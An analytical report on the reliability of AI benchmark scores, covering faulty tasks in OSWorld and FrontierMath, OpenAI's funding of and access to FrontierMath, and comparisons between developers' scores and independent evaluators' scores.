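XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 issues in its OSWorld benchmark when it produced OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark later that year and still found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks. One reviewer inspected every task, and a second checked a random sample.

In one task, the model must fill the gaps in a table of prices and calculate a result. The official answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI got 25.27. The instructions for another task specify hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the checking script also requires a pick-up time of noon. In a third, the model is told to "zoom out a little bit" from 260%, but the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

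About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites, so they can break when a site changes. XLANG Lab has continued to correct the instructions, and changed another 10% of them between July and the review. These corrections make the benchmark fairer but make old and new scores harder to compare, since a score can rise because the tasks were fixed rather than because the model improved.

If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 90%, so Mythos Preview's corrected score of 85.4% needs no special explanation. A wrong official answer can help to detect memorisation. In one task, the correct price is 25.27 but the official answer is 24.93, so a model that calculates the price correctly fails. A model that answers 24.93 has probably seen the answer or made the same mistake as the task's author.

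Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a separate benchmark of 108 longer tasks that XLANG Lab has since made. The benchmark grades each task on many checkpoints, so one faulty checkpoint has little effect on the partial score. But Epoch AI's chart counts only tasks on which every checkpoint passes. If each task had 20 checkpoints, and each checkpoint had a 1% chance of being faulty, about 18% of tasks would have at least one faulty checkpoint.

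### Errors in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's own benchmark, FrontierMath, turned out to have far more errors than Epoch AI first estimated. The original estimate was that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. The grading program was at fault in one of them, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five OpenAI entries that had solved that problem. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems.

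Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12, 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers:

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Of the original 350 problems, 147 (42%) had errors, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra's later Tier 4 score of 97.6% is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private Tier 4 problems in the corrected version, so faulty problems aren't needed to explain it. On the original version, that score would have looked very suspicious if all 19 faulty problems had been unsolvable, because the highest possible score would have been 62%.

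Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 had much the same effect. The higher FrontierMath scores are also weak evidence against memorisation, since changing an answer would give credit to models that had worked out the right one and take it from models that had memorised the old one.

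## FrontierMath: private questions, developer funding and outside testing

Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath off the web, which hides it from the public and most AI developers. However, OpenAI, whose models are among those compared on the benchmark, paid for it, owns the original problems and has most of the solutions.

### The commission

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which became Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The agreement lets OpenAI see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to about 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

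More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong thread, reports that, to prevent leaks, contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or work on them in online tools such as Overleaf. Many contributors did not know that an AI company would receive their work.

### OpenAI's score for o3

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI previewed its o3 model and said it scored over 25%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this was with "aggressive test-time compute", meaning it used a great deal of computing while answering (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article).

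Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper the same day, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers. These facts became public in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in the LessWrong thread that the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access, and called the lack of openness a mistake. Epoch AI said in its own statement that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying.

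Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. Several people in the thread wanted this in writing. One of the benchmark's contributors doubted that a written agreement would help much, because outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept it, and people often train on data without noticing.

A promise not to train on the problems also does not rule out other uses. A company could test many experimental models on FrontierMath and keep developing the ones that scored best, without training on any of the problems. The final score would then be too high, for the same reason that the best score among many private Chatbot Arena entries is too high. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

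The held-out set was unfinished in January, so it could not settle the matter. Besiroglu had first written as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said it was still being developed. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but Epoch AI could not "vouch for it" before running its own test, The Decoder reported.

### Why Epoch AI's score was lower

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On April 18 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), Epoch AI published its own result for the model, a score of about 10%. Newer models have long since passed both scores, but the gap between them is still instructive because several of its possible causes can be checked.

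The best-supported explanation for the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10% is that OpenAI used more computing at test time. Chen had said that the 25% came from a setting that used an unusually large amount of computing, and TechCrunch points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. If that lower figure came from an ordinary run of the preview model, as seems likely, extra computing could account for most of the gap. Epoch AI's test also used fairly little computing. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold, to a million per problem, because models kept reaching it, so the released o3 probably had about 100,000.

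The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, had tested the preview of o3. It said that the public o3 was "a different model" and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse on the foundation's tests. This is good evidence that customers got a weaker system, but it doesn't show how much weaker it was on FrontierMath.

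OpenAI also used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. A score of 25% on the first set means solving about 45 problems. If all 180 were still in the larger set, and o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the 110 others, it would have scored 15.5%. The change of problems could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness. The two harnesses were different, since Epoch AI says it did not use OpenAI's method. But neither organisation published a run of the same model in both harnesses, so there is no way to estimate the effect.

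Some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained on the answers. The drop from 25% to 10% is poor evidence for this. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Epoch AI's test, so a model that had memorised a fifth of those would have scored about 16% without solving any others. The released o3 scored 10%, so it had evidently not memorised many. This does not rule out memorisation by the December preview, because Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs of it.

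### Who can see the problems

OpenAI later paid for Tier 4 as well, on terms that hide more from it. Epoch AI described the access rules in March 2026, in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The held-out part of Tiers 1–3 gives weaker protection than its name suggests, because OpenAI has the questions, though not the 53 solutions. It could hire mathematicians to solve them or write similar problems for training. There is no evidence that it has done either. OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions for 20 problems in Tier 4.

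The corrected version from June 2026 has 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4. For that version, Epoch AI says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset".

Other developers have no such access, so OpenAI may have an advantage even if it never trains on the problems, because it can study where its models fail. Keeping the problems off the web prevents the kind of leak that affected SWE-bench, but it doesn't make OpenAI's test of its own model independent. For that, someone else has to run the test, preferably on problems OpenAI has never seen.

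### How Epoch AI runs its tests

In Epoch AI's standard setup, the model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds per run. It submits its answer as a short Python function, which the grader executes. The harness forces the model to answer at 660,000 tokens and ends the attempt at a million.

When a model was not available through a programming interface, Epoch AI's staff typed the problems into the developer's web app and graded the answers by hand, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes. The web apps could search the internet, which Epoch AI allows because the problems are not online and looking up mathematical papers is a normal part of research. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about, which let it skip much of the intended work.

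Testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company's servers. Commenters on LessWrong worried that a developer could recover the problems from its logs, although some services promise not to keep any. Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers "for data security", which is possible only if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

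Epoch AI tested Google's mathematics system by entering the Tier 4 problems into its interface and collecting the answers itself. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). The system solved 23 of 48 problems. Testing this way protects the questions better than handing them over, but the score is not comparable with Epoch AI's standard results because Google's system used its own tools and had no token limit.

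OpenAI has also run FrontierMath itself and left the grading to Epoch AI, which counts 16 such runs of ChatGPT Agent. An outside grader can confirm that the submitted answers are right, but has to trust the developer about how the model produced them.

### The same scores in two places

OpenAI's table gives GPT-5.5 scores of 51.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 35.4% on Tier 4. These percentages are consistent with testing on the full private sets of 290 and 48 problems. OpenAI did not have 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, so it almost certainly needed Epoch AI's help to get that score. Epoch AI had tested GPT-5.4 Pro before its release and may well have done the same for GPT-5.5.

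The figures for GPT-5.4 Pro support this reading. Epoch AI reported 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, and OpenAI published 50.0% and 38.0%. A single run on Tier 4's 48 problems cannot give 38.0%, since 18 correct answers make 37.5% and 19 make 39.6%. OpenAI seems to have added a decimal zero to Epoch AI's rounded figure.

The two organisations' scores for GPT-5.4 Pro are identical, probably because they are the same measurement, so a reader should not count them as two results. A score that looks like a developer's own may also be more independent than it seems. OpenAI could have made that clear with a footnote like the one crediting Scale AI for MCP Atlas.

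GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, where OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, gives the same scores for the two OpenAI models but 90.2% for Fable 5, a difference of one problem. It also reports that models have solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch AI considers the tier saturated. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

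OpenAI changed some of the scores in its Astra announcement after publishing it. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page and found that Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%. The starting figures match OpenAI's Tier 4 row, and every figure corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 41, so the benchmark is very probably FrontierMath. If so, Fable 5.1 was two problems ahead of Sol in the first snapshot, one behind in the second and level in the third. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, but these changes were made after the page was live.

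A score can easily change by one or two problems by chance. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the old Tier 4, and it solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total. GPT-5.4, which scored 27.1% in OpenAI's table, solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten further runs by Epoch AI.

### Problems OpenAI has and problems it lacks

If a model had learned FrontierMath's answers through OpenAI's access, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

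| | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The differences in the two rows go in opposite directions, and Epoch AI reports that neither is statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. On Tier 4, where the held-out problems are better protected, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen (55%) and 7 of the other 28 (25%). Chance would produce a split at least that unlikely about 7% of the time.

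GPT-5 Pro's results were similar. It solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and five of them were held out, although only 20 of the tier's 48 problems are held out.

These results make it unlikely that OpenAI's access greatly inflated its Tier 4 scores, but they are less reassuring about Tiers 1–3. If GPT-5.4 Pro's true level were its held-out score of 42%, its overall score of 50% would be about 8 points too high, and 53 problems are too few to rule that out. The comparison also assumes that the held-out problems are as hard as the others. Results for a Claude or Gemini model on the same two groups would help test this, because their developers have none of the solutions. If those models showed the same 10-point gap, it would mean that the held-out problems are harder.

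### Problems without known answers

Epoch AI has since made benchmarks from unsolved problems, which have no solutions for a funder to receive in advance. For one of them, Open Problems, it sells access to the programs that check a proposed solution. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI promises to grant this access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity", unlike in its original agreement with OpenAI.

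In September 2026, Epoch AI released another benchmark, made up of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The problems and the harness are public, and each attempt has a budget of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), nobody had solved any of the problems as of August 2026, so a model with an earlier training cutoff could not have memorised a solution. As solutions appear, Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved at those models' training cutoffs.

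A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI published both results but kept 3% as Astra's official score because only the benchmark run had followed the fixed rules.

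## What independent evaluators do and how their results compare

A test can be independent in some respects and not in others. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, for example, but OpenAI paid for the questions and has most of the solutions. For any outside result, it is worth asking who wrote the questions, who holds them, who ran the model, who graded its answers and who paid. These are the answers to the first four questions for several tests from 2026, starting with an ordinary first-party score:

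| Test | Wrote the questions | Holds the questions | Ran the model | Graded the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's system cards | Scale AI | Public | Anthropic | Automatic tests |
| SWE-bench Verified at Epoch AI | SWE-bench's makers and OpenAI | Public | Epoch AI | Automatic tests |
| SWE-bench Pro's private tasks | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI | Automatic tests |
| USAMO 2026 at MathArena | Contest organisers | Public after the contest | MathArena | Language models |
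| CritPt (physics) | Physicists | Answers behind a grading service | Artificial Analysis | Automatic grader |
| CursorBench (programming) | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, held-out set | Harvey | Harvey | Harvey | A language model |
| Simulated network attacks | UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | Counts completed steps |

In its June system card, Anthropic cites Artificial Analysis' scores on CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level problems. Claude Mythos 5 scored 28.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.1%, results consistent with 20 and 19 solved problems. Anthropic did not take part in the grading, but it controlled access to Mythos 5.

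Cursor takes its tasks from real programming work and runs them in the tool its customers use, so its scores are probably a good guide to how a model will perform in that tool. But Cursor also sells its own models, and outsiders cannot inspect its tasks. Outsiders cannot inspect Scale AI's private SWE-bench Pro tasks either, so they cannot check for the kinds of faults OpenAI found by reading the public ones.

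Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 13.3% of its benchmark's held-out tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 10.4% and GPT-5.5 2.1%. The default grader is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might favour other Claude models' work even though Harvey is independent of Anthropic. Harvey could check for this by having another company's model grade the same documents.

It is often hard to find out who paid for an evaluation. Artificial Analysis (2026) says in its announcement that it "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation" of Fable 5, but not whether Anthropic paid for the work. Even an unpaid tester may want to stay on good terms with a developer that controls early access to its models.

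It also matters who publishes the findings. METR, a nonprofit, studies how well AI models can work on their own, including on AI research. Anthropic reported in June and again in September that METR's testing of its newest models was consistent with its own assessment. That is useful evidence, but METR's own reports are a better source where they exist, because Anthropic is summarising a test of its own product.

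### How Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI describes its procedure in unusual detail, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It uses 484 of the 500 tasks and leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its computers, often because their tests need internet access or their projects need incompatible versions of other software.

In the worst case, a model that solved all 484 tasks but could solve none of the other 16 would score 100% instead of 96.8%. Epoch AI expects a much smaller effect, because models in the SWE-bench team's own runs had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. Removing the excluded tasks from GPT-5 Mini's score on that team's leaderboard changes it only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Developers have also left out tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it got all 500 to work.

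For each task, the model receives the bug report, the code and a short prompt that explains its tools and tells it not to change the tests. It can run commands, and it can edit files with either an Anthropic-style or an OpenAI-style editor. After every step, it receives the result and its remaining token budget.

The budget is 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of cached text, which the model's provider has already processed at an earlier step. The second limit has to be larger because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, the model will have reread about this many tokens after *n* steps:

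5,000 × *n*² / 2

That reaches 20 million after about 89 steps, when the conversation contains only about 450,000 tokens. A model that exceeds either limit must submit whatever it has finished. Epoch AI says this happens only in unusual cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop.

On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI made major changes to its harness, environments and token limits. It then retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. The models had not changed, so the old setup had understated what they could do. A reader who saw in January that a developer's score was higher than Epoch AI's might have blamed the developer for a gap that came partly from Epoch AI's setup.

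### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In one of its private tests, The Last Ones, a model has to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* reports results for ten attempts per model. Claude Mythos Preview completed every step in three attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 28 steps in its best attempt.

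The difference between three successes and two is far too small to rank the models. The institute compares models at the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.5 would look better in a comparison at equal cost because, by the post's estimate, it costs four to five times less per token.

The institute cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Success therefore did not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. The institute has since reported that newer models can beat much harder networks.

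### First-party and outside scores side by side

Each pair below compares a developer's score with an outside evaluator's. The settings usually differ as well as the tester, which makes the comparison less than ideal. The gap is the developer's score minus the outside score, in percentage points. The benchmarks include OfficeQA Pro, 133 questions from the data company Databricks about old US Treasury documents, and GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice science questions.

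| Model and benchmark | Developer | Outside tester | Gap | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, OfficeQA Pro | 66.2% | 48.1% (Databricks) | +18.1 | Extracted text or page images |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Toolathlon | 59.3% | 52.8% (public leaderboard) | +6.5 | Frozen data, reasoning effort |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8% | About 46% at most (Artificial Analysis) | Roughly +4 or more | Not clear |
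| Claude Opus 4.8, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 78.9% (the maintainers) | +3.8 | Harness |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% (Epoch AI) | +1.6 | Testers' own prompts and settings |
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% (Epoch AI) | +1.2 | Testers' own prompts and settings |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 83.8% (the maintainers) | +0.5 | Harness |
| Claude Opus 4.6, USAMO 2026 | 42.3% | 47.0% (MathArena) | −4.7 | Grading run |

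The developer's score is higher in seven of the eight rows, usually by less than 7 points. These pairs are not a random sample, so we cannot infer the typical gap from them.

The largest gap arose because Anthropic selected the relevant OfficeQA documents in advance and gave them to the model as text, while Databricks made the model read images of the pages. The setup also affected the newer model's lead. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 scored 67.1%, 0.9 points ahead of Opus 4.8. In Databricks' test, Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards, led Opus 4.8 by 9.8 points.

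Anthropic used Databricks' figures in its summary table. The figures give Anthropic's models lower scores but a much larger improvement from one model to the next. Anthropic also had a good reason to use them, because Databricks had tested GPT-5.5 in the same way.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 53%, while Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools. Fable 5's safeguards sent 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8, but this explains little of the gap. Opus 4.8 scored 9.2 points lower than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, so using it for 9% of typical questions would lower the score by about 0.8 points. Opus 4.8 also scored lower with Artificial Analysis than with Anthropic, which suggests a general difference between their methods. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to the newer model was similar in both tests, at 9.2 points for Anthropic and more than 7 for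 Artificial Analysis.

A developer's score can also be lower than an independent evaluator's. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on USAMO to check its own grading against MathArena's, and its score was 4.7 points lower, or about two of the contest's 42 marks. Anthropic counted only the lowest of three graders' marks, so a single strict grader could have lowered the score. Chance variation between runs could also explain the gap. Either way, the comparison gives no evidence that lenient grading produced Mythos Preview's 97.6% on the same contest.

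MathArena guards against memorised answers mainly by using new questions. *MathArena* (2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven recent competitions. The project has since added ArXivMath, which takes new problems every month from the summaries of recent research papers. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on 71 of these problems and compared its score of 78.5% with MathArena's score of 71.5% for GPT-5.5. A row in a release table can therefore contain both a developer's own score and an independent one.

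### Studies of many models

In 2025, Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with published scores and found no significant difference for any model. The published score for Mistral Large came from another tester, and the other seven came from the models' developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's scores, and the seven together averaged 1.1 points higher.

Epoch AI's statistical test could have missed a small bias, because it would detect a gap for a single model only if the gap reached about 4 to 6 points. The test's standard errors come mostly from the small number of questions, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so much of that uncertainty should cancel out when we compare their scores. The data are good evidence against large exaggeration on GPQA, but developers could still have gained a point or so from favourable settings.

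In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) compared 194 matched pairs of scores and found a larger gap. Developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55 points according to SPAR, the research programme that supported the project. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

The matching is a weak point. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project took scores from three databases and used a language model to decide which models, benchmarks and methods matched. The project audited its method and found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and an arbitrary rule for outliers. The page also calls a gap of 0.2 points "typical", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless a minority of pairs have very large gaps.

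Developers can report a score 5 points higher than an outside evaluator's without having made anything up, because they usually know how to get the best results from their own models, while an outsider may use one standard setup for every model. The gap was small on GPQA, where the model only has to answer a multiple-choice question. It may be larger on tests with tools and time limits, which have more settings to get right.

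Settings vary even on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same settings. A gap of a few points between two single runs may therefore be due to chance alone.

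Most published scores have no second score for comparison. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. They also examined 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold.

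That threshold does not account for chance, and two runs on a small benchmark can easily differ by 5%. The figure also does not show which party scored higher. It supports the claim that published scores are hard to compare more strongly than the claim that developers exaggerate.

Missing details make the gaps harder to explain. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers' entries included none of the basic settings and the outsiders' included 16.6% of them. The database may have failed to capture some settings. But *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found similar reporting gaps. Of those reports, 22 copied at least some rivals' scores from elsewhere, eight retested the rivals under one setup, and only eight included any third-party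 evaluation.

### Refusals, short deadlines and cost

Safeguards can leave an outside tester unsure which model it has measured. The newsletter article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI treated Fable 5's refusals on GPQA Diamond in two ways. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18%, the second-best result. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

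About 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score must therefore have come from Opus 4.8. The higher score is close to Anthropic's 94.1% for Mythos 5 but only weakly confirms it, because a different model supplied so many of the answers. The lower score is more useful to someone whose software has no fallback model.

Testers on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, had to find out which model had done each task, because Claude Code recorded switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 22.0% when the testers included tasks that Opus 4.8 had taken over. GPT-5.5 scored higher on both sets, with 23.8% and 24.0%.

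Evaluators may also get early access too late to run a full test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out for itself, but ARC Prize had time to run only the "High" effort level. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the model scored 88.3% at High and 90.4% at Max, so Max might have raised the ARC-AGI-3 score too.

Developers sometimes argue that an outside evaluator's setup lowers their model's score. OpenAI retested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with its latest programming interface and two additional settings, and said the model then beat Opus 5. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not a harness designed for the test. The Decoder takes this as a concession that ARC Prize's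 run had disadvantaged OpenAI's model.

Chollet admits that using different settings for different companies could make a comparison unfair, but finds this acceptable if the tester reports the settings and cost. Using the same setup for everyone can also be unfair, because it can favour whichever model happens to suit that setup.

Running the full Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Humanity's Last Exam alone cost about $2,200 with Fable 5. At these prices, a small organisation may test only one effort level or make a single attempt at each task. Finding the cause of a gap between two scores costs even more, because the tester has to repeat the benchmark while changing one setting at a time. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using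 them anyway* reports that the effort of reproducing known results slows outside testing of open-source models.

### Keeping the questions private

ARC Prize has to send its questions to the companies whose models it tests. It requires them to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that it could still leak. It therefore divides its unpublished tasks into two groups. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models and 120 fully private ones for final scoring in ARC Prize's competition.

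After Fable 5 launched, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic's terms let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize had to either publish no score or expose questions that it wanted to reuse, since each test of a commercial model makes a private benchmark slightly less private.

The forum post *How far behind are open models* says that its authors and METR, like Epoch AI, use outside hosting companies when they test open-weight models on private questions. This protects the questions but may lower the score, because some hosts run a model less well than others. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran the same OpenAI model on a mathematics contest 32 times at each of several hosts. The results differed surprisingly between hosts.

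### Memorised answers in outside tests

Memorised answers raise both the developer's score and the score from an independent rerun, so the gap between the two can't show whether a model memorised answers. Donahue's study therefore cannot detect training on benchmark questions.

Testing a model on public and private tasks of the same kind is more informative. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public tasks in Anthropic's test and 10.4% on the held-out tasks in Harvey's. If the model had memorised many public answers, we would expect it to do better on the public tasks. The benchmark appeared only in May 2026, so answers had little time to spread. Anthropic also gave the model fewer tools than Harvey's public harness does, which could have hidden a small benefit from memorisation.

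Keeping questions private does not stop a developer from preparing for a test's format. Opus 5 was well ahead of earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic developed the model. But on Witness, a researcher's private set of puzzle games, it scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, though not necessarily on the exact tasks. The two tests may also measure different skills.

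*How far behind are open models* compared open-weight and closed models on separate groups of public and private benchmarks. The closed models' lead was almost twice as large on the private ones. This may be because developers of open models prepare more heavily for public tests, or because their models have memorised more of the answers. But poor hosting could also lower the open models' scores on private tests, so the difference cannot be attributed to memorisation alone.
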